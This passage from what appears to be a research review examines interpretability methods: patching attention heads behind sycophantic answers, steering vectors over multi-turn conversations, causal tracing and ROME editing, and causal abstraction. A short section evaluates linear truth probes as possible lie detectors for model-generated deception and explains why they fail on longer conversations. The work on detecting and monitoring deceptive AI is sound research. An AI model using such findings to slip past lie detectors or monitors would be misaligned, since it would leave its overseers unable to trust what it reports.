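A slope of 1.01 means that the late heads have nearly the same effects in both models, at least when measured as shares of each model's own shift in the logit difference. The effects of the strongest early heads more than doubled. Chen and colleagues conclude that training after the base stage barely changed answer retrieval and amplified the heads that carry an opinion.

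The effects do seem to have grown with tuning, but the doubling is probably somewhat exaggerated. The ten early heads are those with the strongest effects in the tuned model, and heads selected this way tend to look weaker in any other model. With a correlation of 0.68, we would expect them to be about 1.5 times as strong in the tuned model even if tuning had only reshuffled the effects, but the actual ratio is 2.3. The slope and the correlation together also imply that the spread of effects across all the early heads roughly doubled ($1.33 / 0.68 \approx 2$).

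It's less clear that tuning caused this growth. The base model has no chat template, so Chen and colleagues gave it plain text, while the tuned model got the same wording inside its template. Both the weights and the template therefore changed, and either could have strengthened the early heads. This is less of a problem for the late heads, because if both changes had large effects, those effects would have to cancel almost exactly to produce a slope of 1.01.

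Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) acknowledge the same confound in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*. They asked the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B open-ended questions such as "what fascinates you?" The tuned model received chat prompts, but the base model received raw prompts because it can't process the chat template's tokens. Words such as "consciousness" and "meaning" each appeared in 25–34% of the tuned model's replies, but in less than about 9% of the base model's. Tuning may have amplified an existing tendency to talk about philosophy of mind, but the difference in prompt format could also explain the gap.

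They also studied two tuned models using sparse autoencoders trained on the base models, which is common because researchers have released few autoencoders for tuned models. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they had an autoencoder trained on the tuned model itself. Suppressing its features broke 12.5% to 20.8% of the replies to unrelated requests, such as a request for a recipe, whereas random edits of about the same size broke none. Feature edits also did more damage than matched random edits in the two models with base-trained autoencoders, so this finding doesn't depend on using an autoencoder trained on a different model. They also found that suppressing three features together does a kind of damage that suppressing one doesn't, but this held only partly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

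### Separating the weights from the template

To remove the confound, researchers should apply the same intervention in a crossed design, with both sets of weights and both formats. Let $E$ be the size of its effect. The first subscript is B for base weights or T for tuned ones, and the second is $p$ for plain text or $c$ for chat. The confounded comparison is then the sum of two effects:

$$E_{T,c} - E_{B,p} = \underbrace{(E_{T,p} - E_{B,p})}_{\text{weights}} + \underbrace{(E_{T,c} - E_{T,p})}_{\text{template}}$$

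Chen and colleagues measured only the two terms on the left. Running the tuned model on plain text would give them $E_{T,p}$ and separate the two effects. This is cheap, because a tuned model can continue plain text as well. The fourth condition, the base model with a template, would show whether the template matters only after tuning:

$$(E_{T,c} - E_{T,p}) - (E_{B,c} - E_{B,p})$$

The fourth condition, the base model with the chat template, is the hardest to run because the base model hasn't learned what the template's tokens mean. One workaround would be to label the turns with ordinary words such as "User" and "Assistant" in both models, and to add the real template as an extra condition for the tuned model. Maczan describes the disclaimer study as a crossed design, but the study also lacks the fourth condition, and it steered only the tuned models.

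Researchers need to test the same heads or directions in all four conditions. If they select them again in each condition, they'll find the strongest ones every time and could miss a loss of effect in the original ones. They should report margins as well as rates, since the chat template changes the baseline.

### When the relevant words come earlier

Longer conversations have caused a clear failure, though of a probe rather than an intervention. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025) tests linear probes trained to separate true statements from false ones in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. The researchers turned 5,202 statements on six topics into three kinds of short conversation in which the assistant ends with a true or false claim, and made longer versions that continue after the claim. Each probe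 used the activation at the last token, from one layer between 12 and 20, and the researchers always tested it on a topic left out of training.

Probes trained on single statements worked quite well on the short conversations but very poorly on the longer ones. Training on short conversations instead of statements didn't help. A more elaborate probe from earlier work, designed to handle negated statements, failed in the same way. The small size of the datasets doesn't seem to explain this, because the pattern remained when the researchers reduced the activations from 4,096 dimensions to 100.

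The researchers suggest that small talk after the lie draws the last token's attention away from it. They therefore ended every conversation with a fixed phrase asking the model to consider whether the conversation contained truth or lies. Transfer from short to long conversations improved greatly in all three formats, although transfer between the short formats sometimes got slightly worse. A control phrase asking the model to count letters helped less, but was still better than no phrase, so part of the improvement comes from ending every prompt with the same words.

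The models may still represent the lie despite this failure. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens read the activation only at the last token, and the information may still be available at the tokens of the lie itself. Applying the probe there would test this. The key phrase might also change what the probe detects. When the prompt includes a question about lies, the activation at the last token may contain the model's answer, which may be absent in an ordinary conversation.

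Even with the key phrase, these probes wouldn't be ready for use as lie detectors. The researchers subtracted the average activation for each format and topic, which removes any difference in threshold between formats. A detector monitoring a single live conversation has no such average to subtract. The conversations were also written in advance, so the "lies" are false sentences given to the models, not ones the models generated.

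Interventions on attention heads have transferred better, at least over two turns. Chen and colleagues repeated their patching experiment on the early heads in four other settings and compared the results with those from the original format.

| Setting | Correlation with original effects | Top ten heads shared |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions without answer letters | 0.85 | 8 |
| User describes the wrong answer without using its words | 0.86 | 8 |
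| User proposes a wrong answer after the model has answered correctly | 0.73 | 8 |
| User only asks "Are you sure?" after the model has answered correctly | 0.27 | 4 |

The heads that carry an opinion are therefore mostly the same in a second turn as in the first. But "Are you sure?", an equally ordinary form of pressure, involves largely different heads. Several of these encode the model's original answer, and Chen and colleagues think these heads suppress that answer. Ablating the opinion heads might therefore have little effect when a user expresses doubt without proposing an answer.

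In the two-turn conversations, the opinion is in the latest message, close to where the model answers. Nobody has tested the opinion heads on an opinion from several turns back, and the truth probes failed when other text followed the important sentence. In the trivia experiment, Chen and colleagues measured only the logits of the first token of each answer, so it isn't a full test of free generation either.

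### From one token to twenty turns

Attention heads selected by their effect on probabilities can also affect whole replies. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) studied errors that occur when different kinds of input, such as text and an image, conflict. It used patching to find heads that drive these errors and heads that resist them, then zeroed those heads while five models generated replies to 500 new examples. Removing the driving heads lowered the error rate, and removing the resisting heads raised it. Removing both gave a rate in between, while removing random heads made little difference.

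When a model generates text freely, a behaviour can also become rarer just because the text has broken down. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Qwen3-1.7B along a feature that seemed to represent AI disclaimers, and the disclaimer rate fell from 87.5% to 34.4%. A standard check for loops and very short replies found no broken text. But only 12 of the 96 replies had a varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word phrases, compared with 89 without steering. A similar edit in Gemma-2-2B lowered the rate from 97% to 61% and left 89% of the replies intact, so that drop is more likely to be a real change of style.

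This problem gets worse over many turns. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-8B towards five concepts, such as islands or mathematical operations, in 20-turn conversations. They ran 30 conversations per method and used a language model to judge whether each reply expressed the concept and whether it was fluent. The table compares the first three turns with the last three.

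| Method | Expresses the concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition (CAA) | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| Linear-AcT | 66% → 59% | 83% → 76% | 52% → 37% |
| Contrastive covariance steering (CCS) | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| Instruction in the prompt, no steering | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |

The combined score for CAA, the standard form of steering, fell from 36% to 10% because the model got stuck in repetitive loops, which made its replies less fluent. The direction still worked, since the replies expressed the concept as often as before. With the written instruction, the replies stayed fluent but expressed the concept less.

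Xenos and colleagues developed CCS, the method that did best, so it would be useful for others to repeat the comparison. They also chose each method's settings using only the first turn. Even on that turn, CAA's replies were fluent only 65% of the time, which suggests that the chosen strength was already close to the point where text breaks down. A weaker setting might have kept working for more turns, but the replies would probably have expressed the concept less often.

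*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) found a milder version of the same pattern in Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers instructed the model to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered it back towards honesty or compassion. All three steering methods maintained honesty over 5 turns and compassion over 10. The method that added the same vector to every token produced the most repetition, and its text became less coherent in the 10-turn conversations. The other two methods, which the researchers developed, changed only tokens that fell on the wrong side of a threshold, and their text stayed coherent.

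So in both studies, steering kept its effect on the content of the replies, and the main decline was in the quality of the text. A likely reason is that the effects of steering accumulate. Each reply becomes part of the prompt for the next, so a repeated phrase makes further repetition more likely. Models also usually store the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. If researchers steered those tokens, later tokens attend to the altered keys and values and also receive the steering vector themselves.

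Researchers could find out how much of the damage comes from the conversation history with two tests. In the first, they would steer the model only at turn 20 of a conversation it had written without steering. In the second, they would turn steering off and let the model continue a conversation it had written while steered. If the text breaks down only in the second test, the accumulated history is responsible. If it breaks down only in the first, the direction itself works less well in a long context.

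## Does finding where a behaviour is computed tell us how to change it?

Researchers often support a claim about where a model computes something by intervening there and showing that the output changes. This combines two questions: which components carry a behaviour (localisation), and where an intervention would change it (control). A model could compute an answer in one place even though an intervention elsewhere would change it just as easily, or an edit at the place where the model writes the answer could have little effect.

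### Tracing facts and editing them

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced *causal tracing*, which looks for the layers where a model recalls a fact, and *ROME*, which changes the fact by editing the model's weights. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing results help in choosing which layers to edit.

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model puts a probability of 0.923 on "Seattle". Adding random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. Researchers then restore the original activation $v$ at one token and layer and measure how much of the lost probability returns:

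$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise}, v) - p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})}{p(\text{Seattle}) - p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})}$$

Hase and colleagues restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time and took the largest effect at any token.

ROME treats the second weight matrix of an MLP as a memory that turns an input vector into an output vector. It adds a rank-one matrix (the product of a column and a row), chosen so that the subject of the fact now leads to a new, false answer. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, ROME edits layer 6 by default, because of tracing effects averaged over many facts. Hase and colleagues scored an edit by how far it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the possible increase:

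$$\text{edit success} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

In GPT-J, tracing a fact to a layer did little to predict whether editing that layer would work. If tracing showed where to edit, edits at layer 6 would work best for the facts traced there. Across 652 facts the model knew, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success at layer 6 was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

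These figures partly reflect a ceiling effect. Edit success averaged 99% at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so there was almost no variation within a layer for tracing to predict. The 94.7% probably comes mostly from the difference between the last layer and the rest. But the ceiling can't explain everything, because tracing also added little in tests where the choice of layer explained less. The researchers tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or making the model more confident of it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. Tracing could have helped explain the remaining 41.5%, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

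The strongest result for tracing came from a task called *Fact Forcing*, which edits the model to give the right answer while the noise stays on the subject. This is nearly the same problem that causal tracing poses. With fine-tuning as the editing method, tracing added about 3 points, compared with 1.5 in the other experiments. The relationship is statistically clear but too weak to help choose a layer.

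Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing a fact and editing it are separate problems. Tracing shows where the model carries the fact when it answers, while an edit only has to override the fact somewhere. They suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to. They admit this is puzzling, because swapping a transformer's layers usually ruins the model, so it should matter where information enters. They still think tracing provides other insights. For example, it drew attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

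The result also weakens the case for confirming a location by editing it. If an edit succeeds at almost every layer, its success at layer 6 is little evidence that the model stores the fact there.

### One wrong sign

Agarwal and colleagues asked a similar question about steering, using a behaviour that depends on a single token. When Qwen-2.5-72B computed the determinant of a 4×4 matrix, it wrote a minus in front of the third term, where the rule requires a plus. It did the rest of the arithmetic correctly but got 323 instead of 83.

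The researchers collected such errors from five models on two tasks, determinants and integration by parts. They replayed each solution up to the token before the sign and measured the *sign lead*, the logit of the sign the model wrote minus that of the other sign. They used 1,000 cases to choose layers and set pass marks, then recorded their predictions before testing 2,253 new cases. Both sets included correct solutions. Of the 29 predictions they scored, 23 passed. One was that Phi-4 would resist steering, presumably because it had already done so in the first set.

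To locate the decision, they applied the logit lens at every layer and noted where the sign lead was largest. Among errors with a final lead of at least 2 logits, 70–100% had their peak in the last quarter of the network, depending on the model and task. They then used direct logit attribution to identify two or three late MLP layers in each model.

This localisation is rather loose. The last quarter of Llama-3.3-70B is 20 layers, and four of the five models also peaked in their last quarter on all 48 plain subtraction problems. The logit lens detects a sign only once it is expressed as output scores, so an earlier layer could have computed the sign in some other form.

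The steering direction comes from the output matrix. It is the row for minus less the row for plus, adjusted for the final normalisation and scaled to length 1:

$$d \propto W_U[-] - W_U[+], \qquad \tilde{m} = m - \alpha\,(m \cdot d)\,d$$

Here $m$ is the output of a late MLP layer and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. The edit removes what the layer writes along $d$ at $\alpha = 1$, and reverses and doubles it at $\alpha = 3$. The table shows the results of editing two layers in each model at $\alpha = 3$. The column for late peaks covers both sets of cases, and the other columns cover only the new cases.

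| Model and task | Errors with a late peak | Average change in lead on wrong minus signs | Wrong minus signs flipped | Correct minus signs flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, determinants | 72% | −5.4 | 17 of 41 | 70 of 93 |
| Gemma-3-27B, integration | 70% | −4.0 | 15 of 28 | 63 of 150 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, determinants | 95% | −1.0 | 39 of 114 | 53 of 90 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, integration | 95% | −6.1 | 39 of 56 | 71 of 91 |
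| Qwen-2.5-72B, determinants | 80% | −8.1 | 6 of 25 | 49 of 123 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, integration | 100% | −7.2 | 10 of 25 | 0 of 50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, determinants | 94% | −4.5 | 42 of 121 | 74 of 76 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, integration | 97% | −20.7 | 13 of 14 | 1 of 1 |
| Phi-4, determinants | 97% | −9.0 | 5 of 122 | 2 of 137 |
| Phi-4, integration | 100% | −15.1 | 3 of 68 | 0 of 93 |

The same edit flipped between 4% and 93% of the wrong minus signs, depending on the model, and a model's share of late peaks doesn't predict its flip rate. The 93% comes from only 14 cases, so the true rate could be as low as about two thirds. But Phi-4, which has some of the latest peaks, had the lowest flip rate on both tasks.

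In the controls, random directions of matched size flipped 1 of 923 wrong minus signs across both sets, and editing single layers in the middle of the network had almost no effect in four of the models. Phi-4 needed much stronger edits before editing either kind of layer had much effect. These controls rule out general damage to the model as the explanation, but a random direction barely affects the scores for plus and minus, while $d$ is by construction the direction that separates them. Pushing along $d$ just before the output should therefore lower the score for minus however the model arrived at it.

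### Why Phi-4 resists

Phi-4 doesn't resist at all when measured by the sign lead. Its lead fell further than any other model's on determinants, and only Llama's fell further on integration. Mistral's lead fell by just 1 logit on determinants, yet a third of its wrong minus signs flipped.

Before steering, Phi-4's median lead in the first set of determinants was 17.8 logits, while Mistral's medians were between about 0.5 and 3. Steering roughly halved Phi-4's leads instead of subtracting a fixed amount, so it reversed only the smallest ones. Much of the gap between Phi-4 and the other models therefore comes from the saturation problem.

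A rough calculation supports this. In the new determinant cases, the two edited layers added 1.67 and 1.16 logits to Phi-4's lead on average, according to direct logit attribution. Reversing and doubling these contributions should lower the lead by

$$3 \times (1.67 + 1.16) \approx 8.5$$

and the measured fall was 8.0 for errors with a positive lead. The intervention worked about as well as the attribution implied it would. But the two layers supply only about 14% of an average lead of 19.5 logits, so it couldn't flip most answers. In exploratory tests at $\alpha = 12$, editing a single layer flipped 12 of 57 determinant errors and 29 of 40 integration errors.

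Agarwal and colleagues are right that a map of locations doesn't show these margins, but wrong that researchers can measure them only by intervening. The margins are part of the model's normal output, so someone who had compared them with the layers' contributions could have predicted Phi-4's resistance in advance.

They also propose that the type of mechanism predicts whether steering works, but the results don't fit this. Some late layers are *stamps*, which push towards a minus sign regardless of which sign the model is writing. Others are *amplifiers*, which strengthen whichever sign is already ahead. They expect steering to work better on stamps than on amplifiers. However, Llama is the clearest amplifier and has the highest flip rate, while Qwen has the clearest stamps and flips less often than Gemma or Mistral.

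The distinction between a stamp and an amplifier does help explain what happens to wrong plus signs, because reversing a stamp strengthens a plus and reversing an amplifier weakens it. On determinant problems, the edit flipped none of Qwen's 104 wrong plus signs but 29 of Llama's 68.

### Finding the sign without finding the error

Even where steering changed the models' answers, it didn't make them better at mathematics. On determinants, the edit that flipped 42 of Llama's wrong minus signs also flipped 74 of 76 correct ones. The researchers had found the layers that produce signs, but those layers produce correct and incorrect signs in much the same way.

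The researchers also tried to correct wrong signs in Llama by replacing a late layer's output with its average from correct solutions. This fixed 27 of 189 errors, but the correct solutions had a different mix of plus and minus signs from the errors. When the researchers used only correct solutions with the same written sign as the error, the number fell to 8. In Qwen, the version without this matching fixed at most 3 of 99. These results also suggest that the errors seem to arise earlier, and the late layers then write the result.

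The layers and heads that look most important may also have little effect on the answer. In Qwen, the attention head with the largest direct attribution was head 44 in layer 77. Ablating it lowered the average lead of 5.19 by only 0.17 and flipped none of the 147 signs. Ablating every head in that layer together also flipped none. The single head's small effect is less surprising given that its attribution, though the largest of any head, was only 0.36 logits.

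The mismatch was worse in Phi-4. One of its heads contributed 2.89 logits on determinants, more than any MLP layer, but ablating it lowered the lead by only 0.46, and in a second run by nothing. Either later components compensated almost completely or one of the measurements is wrong. In Gemma, attribution instead understated the effects of two late heads. Both had attributions of about zero, but on the integration task, ablating one raised the lead by about half a logit and ablating the other lowered it by about the same amount. Direct attribution leaves out these effects because the heads act through the MLPs that follow.

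### Inputs that move the wrong way

So far the variation has been between models, but one steering vector can also help on some inputs and backfire on others. The clearest early evidence comes from Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, who tested 40 sets of multiple-choice questions on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. They computed each vector as the usual difference in average activations and applied it at seven strengths $\lambda$ from −1.5 to 1.5. For each question they fitted a line to the logit difference $m$ between the desired answer and the other one:

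$$m(\lambda) \approx s\lambda + c$$

The slope $s$ is positive when steering works as intended and negative when it pushes the model away from the desired answer. The slopes varied widely on every dataset, and on several datasets nearly half were negative.

A vector with no real effect would also produce negative slopes about half the time by chance, so these figures alone don't show that steering backfires. But on some datasets the slopes formed two clusters, one below zero, and whether the desired answer was labelled A or B often explained much of the variation. Steering worked better for answers labelled B on questions about corrigibility (whether the model accepts correction), and for answers labelled A on questions about self-awareness. Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels when they computed the vectors, so balancing isn't enough to prevent this.

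The best layer for steering was very similar across the datasets, so the researchers used one layer per model for all of them. Locating each behaviour's layer more precisely would therefore probably not have explained why some behaviours responded well to steering and others hardly at all.

The geometry of the activations may be more informative. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared 36 of these behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each training question, let $\Delta_i$ be the activation with the desired answer minus the activation with the other one. The steering vector $v$ is the average of these differences, and their agreement with it is

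$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(\Delta_i, v)$$

Suppose that half of the differences are $(1, 2)$ and the other half are $(1, -2)$. Their average is $(1, 0)$, which has a cosine of 0.45 with each. Steering along this average adds the component that the questions share but omits most of the difference between the answers to any one question. Braun found that behaviours with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer inputs on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect. Steering was also more reliable when the activations for the two answers were further apart along the vector, relative to their spread.

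Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction approximates the behaviour poorly. The same pattern could arise if a dataset mixes several behaviours, each with its own good direction. Vectors computed from seven different prompt formats pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, so a vector can work without being the direction the model uses.

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B as it wrote free text. Across 50 behaviours, they found no correlation between the separation of positive and negative examples and how strongly the steered replies expressed the behaviour ($r = -0.045$, $p = 0.756$). This doesn't directly contradict Braun, because Bas and Novak don't appear to have divided the separation by the spread of the examples, and they scored the average level of a behaviour instead of the change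 on each input. A model that is already agreeable would score highly for agreeableness even if steering did nothing. But their result means that Braun's predictors still need to be tested outside multiple-choice questions.

They also found that how well steering works depends on the type of behaviour. Steering expressed personality traits about as well as a written instruction did (90.8 out of 100, against 87.9 for the instruction), but it was much worse at imitating public figures (51.4, against 89.1). They suggest that a vector can strengthen a tendency but does not easily supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person, such as Marie Curie.

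### Does failed control refute an explanation?

There is a good argument that finding where a behaviour is computed should tell us how to change it. The claim that a component causes a behaviour implies that the behaviour would be different if the component were. If researchers edit the component and the behaviour stays the same, the claim has failed a test. They can always reply that other components took over, but if they accept this reply after every failure, no result could count against the claim.

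However, models do contain redundant components, and a correct account of such a model predicts that some edits will fail. If the model still gives the same answer after one of two redundant components is removed, this refutes the claim that the model needs that component, but supports the claim that either one is enough. A failed edit therefore refutes an account only if the account implied that the edit would work.

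Researchers can also test whether components are redundant. If they are, removing the whole group should have a large effect even though removing any one member doesn't. In Qwen, ablating any one of the five layers that Agarwal and colleagues identified lowered the lead on determinant errors by at most 0.46 logits. Ablating all five lowered it by 2.52 and flipped 24 signs, while ablating random sets of five layers lowered it by 0.42 and flipped about 2, so the group clearly matters. The researchers take this as a sign that the layers compensate for one another, but five separate contributions of up to 0.46 could add up to nearly as much, so each layer may just contribute part of the effect.

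Phi-4 fails the same test. Fifteen late MLP layers each contribute to the written sign on determinants, and Agarwal and colleagues regard them as a redundant ensemble. But ablating all fifteen lowered the lead, which had a median of 17.8 logits, by only 1.34. Ablating the five layers chosen for the main test lowered it by 0.19, less than the 2.70 for random sets. Taken at face value, this is evidence against the claim that these layers write the sign. Responding that there must be still more backups would be the excuse described above.

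Another possible reason is that the fifteen-layer test replaced each layer's output with an average, which would have removed little of the push towards minus. Phi-4 wrote minus in most of its solutions, so an average over them would still favour minus. Subtracting the sign direction at only two layers lowered the lead by about 2.7 logits per unit of strength, twice as much as replacing all fifteen outputs. Researchers could check whether the ensemble matters by subtracting that direction at all fifteen layers.

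An explanation is more useful for predicting the effect of an edit if it includes quantities. For Phi-4, "these two layers add 2.8 logits to a lead of about 20" implies that tripling the edit will lower the lead by about 8 logits and leave most signs unchanged, which is what happened. That result supports the explanation, whereas a fall of 1 logit, or of 20, would have counted against it. Without the quantities, "these two layers write the sign" seems to imply that editing the layers will change the sign, so the same result looks like a refutation.

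Successfully changing a behaviour does not necessarily show how the model computes it. ROME can install a false fact at layers where tracing does not find the true one, and a direction taken from the output matrix can change a sign without showing how the model chose it. A failed correction is not always evidence about the mechanism either. In the medical triage study, the steering vector may partly have represented the wording of replies. For the sign errors, it would be useful to compare activity earlier in the network between two solutions that reach the same point and write the same sign, where the sign is right in one and wrong in the other. A difference between them could explain the mistake, and editing it might correct wrong signs without changing the right ones.

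## When does a mechanistic account explain a behaviour?

The result of an edit doesn't settle whether an account is right, so researchers need to say in advance what an account must achieve to count as an explanation. Several groups have proposed criteria. Some measure how much a component matters to a behaviour, while others test a description of what the component computes, which is harder.

### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

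Barez and colleagues define three scores for a set of components $S$. As before, $M$ is the measure of performance, $f(x)$ is the normal run on prompt $x$, and $\tilde{h}$ is a replacement activation. $\bar{S}$ is everything outside $S$, and the averages are over prompts for the behaviour $B$.

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]})\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[M(f(x))\big]}$$

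$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[M\big(f(x_{[\bar{S} \leftarrow \tilde{h}_{\bar{S}}]})\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[M(f(x))\big]}$$

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{|s(S, B)|}{\sum_{B'} |s(S, B')|}$$

Here $s(S, B)$ is the average effect on $B$ of replacing $S$, and the sum covers $B$ and the control behaviours that the researcher chooses. Necessity is the share of performance lost without $S$, and sufficiency is the share that remains when only $S$ works normally. In the IOI task, the three name movers together have a necessity of about 0.05, because other heads compensate for them. The 26-head circuit has a sufficiency of 0.87, which is its faithfulness score written as a fraction.

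The first two scores only make sense if zero on the measure means the behaviour is absent. Suppose a model answers 99% of two-option questions correctly, and removing a component reduces this to 50%, which is chance. The model has lost the ability, but the necessity score is only $1 - 0.50/0.99 \approx 0.49$. The logit difference avoids this problem because zero means no preference between the answers. But the necessity score can then exceed 1. If removal changes the difference from 3 to −1, for example, the score is 1.33.

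Specificity depends on the choice of control tasks. A head that contributes 2 logits to the target task and 0.5 to each control task has a specificity of 0.8 with one control task and 0.5 with four. A head whose effects are a hundred times smaller has the same scores, so researchers should report the effect sizes too. Barez and colleagues also recommend comparing each necessity and sufficiency result with the results for random sets of the same number of components.

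The survey isn't consistent about sufficiency. Its main text isolates $S$ by replacing everything else, as in the formula, but its appendix uses the easier test of patching $S$ from a clean run into a corrupted one.

The framework has further criteria, such as whether the result is stable when researchers rephrase the prompts. One score measures what an explanation does for people:

$$P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

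Researchers can score an explanation by comparing how well people predict the model's behaviour on new inputs with and without it. This test comes closest to the ordinary idea of explaining something, but Barez and colleagues warn that such studies are slow, expensive and subjective. They also concede that any pass mark for their scores may lack a theoretical basis.

Perfect scores for necessity, sufficiency and specificity do not show what $S$ computes. A head could score well on all three even if the description "it copies the name that is left" were false.

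### Swapping values that should be equivalent

*Causal scrubbing*, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests such descriptions. Researchers state which intermediate value each component carries. They then replace the component's activation with its activation on another prompt, chosen at random from those that should give the component the same value. If the description is right, the swap preserves the information the model uses, so the model should perform as well as before.

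Two-digit addition makes a good example. Let $u$ be the sum of the units digits and $t$ the sum of the tens digits. The method taught in school uses a carry $c$, which is 1 if $u$ is at least 10 and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{answer} = 10\,(t + c) + (u \bmod 10)$$

In 27 + 64, the units digits sum to $u = 11$, the tens digits sum to $t = 8$, and the carry is $c = 1$, so the answer is 91. Suppose someone claims that a certain component of a language model encodes only $c$. The sum 35 + 18 also has a carry of 1, so copying the component's activation from that prompt into the run on 27 + 64 should leave the answer at 91. If the model answers 93, the component also encodes information about the units digits.

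A description can pass this test by being too detailed. If the component is said to carry the whole prompt, the only permitted donor is the same prompt, so the swap changes nothing. Passing is therefore most impressive when the component is said to carry very little information.

### Causal abstraction

*Causal abstraction* also covers swaps that should change the answer. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables have counterparts in the network with the same effects. The usual intervention is an *interchange*, which gives a variable the value it has on a different input. If we take $c$ from 18 + 11, where there is no carry, and use it in 27 + 64, the algorithm gives 81 instead of 91. Patching the activation of the component thought to represent $c$ from the first prompt into the second should make the network answer 81 too.

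*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps on which the network gives the algorithm's answer. The table shows what would happen if the component carried the whole units sum $u$, or if the network didn't use it at all.

| Sum | Donor | Answer if the component carries $c$ | If it carries $u$ | If the network doesn't use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 64 | 18 + 11 | 81 | 89 | 91 |
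| 27 + 64 | 35 + 18 | 91 | 93 | 91 |
| 42 + 35 | 27 + 64 | 87 | 81 | 77 |
| 42 + 35 | 18 + 11 | 77 | 79 | 77 |
| Accuracy | | 100% | 0% | 50% |

A component that carries $u$ strongly affects the answer but fails every time, because under the algorithm the swap should change only the tens digit. An unused component scores 50%, because in half the pairs both sums have the same carry. An accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what an unused component would score on the same pairs.

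A variable can correspond to a group of neurons rather than a single one. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a toy network in which two neurons compute $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$. Both are zero if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal, and exactly one is positive if they differ, so the variable "these two are the same" corresponds to the pair of neurons.

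In trained networks, information is usually spread over many neurons at once. Researchers therefore apply an *alignment map* $\varphi$, a reversible function that turns the activation into new coordinates. They swap some of those coordinates and then convert back:

$$\tilde{h} = \varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi(h_{\text{base}}) \text{ with the chosen coordinates taken from } \varphi(h_{\text{donor}})\big)$$

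Distributed alignment search normally restricts $\varphi$ to rotations, which are linear. Geiger and colleagues report that a rotation was enough to find an algorithm in a network that had learned to compare pairs of objects, although no grouping of the network's individual neurons matched that algorithm.

### If the map can do anything

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require $\varphi$ to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without some such restriction, any algorithm that gives the right answers is an abstraction of nearly any network that does. They assume that:

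- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are
- different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer
- some activation at every layer leads to each possible output
- the network is large enough to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order
- the network solves the task

The second assumption is the important one because if every prompt has its own activation, the activation identifies the prompt, and a sufficiently flexible map can work like a lookup table. Given the activations for 27 + 64 and 18 + 11, the map can arrange the swap to produce an activation that leads to 81, whether or not the network ever computes a carry.

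Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on the IOI task, using Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. With non-linear maps, interchange accuracy was 100% even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the largest model, an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only at around step 3,000. The scores of linear maps followed the model's progress more closely and came near 100% only at the end of training.

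A random network doesn't implement an algorithm for finding indirect objects, so in these cases the map must have learned the task. Very flexible probes can also learn the task themselves. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps if there is reason to believe the model represents the variable linearly. Otherwise researchers have to balance the map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed way to do so.

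Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but reject the conclusion that causal abstraction is empty. They regard implementing an algorithm as a minimal condition, which a network can meet even if the algorithm explains little. An elaborate map would let us control one network perfectly on a fixed list of inputs, but we usually want to know what a system will do in new cases or after further training. Suppose a child can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation, and we explain this by saying that she compares the pictures in each pair and then compares the results. She should then also manage with arrows she hasn't seen in the task before. If she fails, our explanation was too general.

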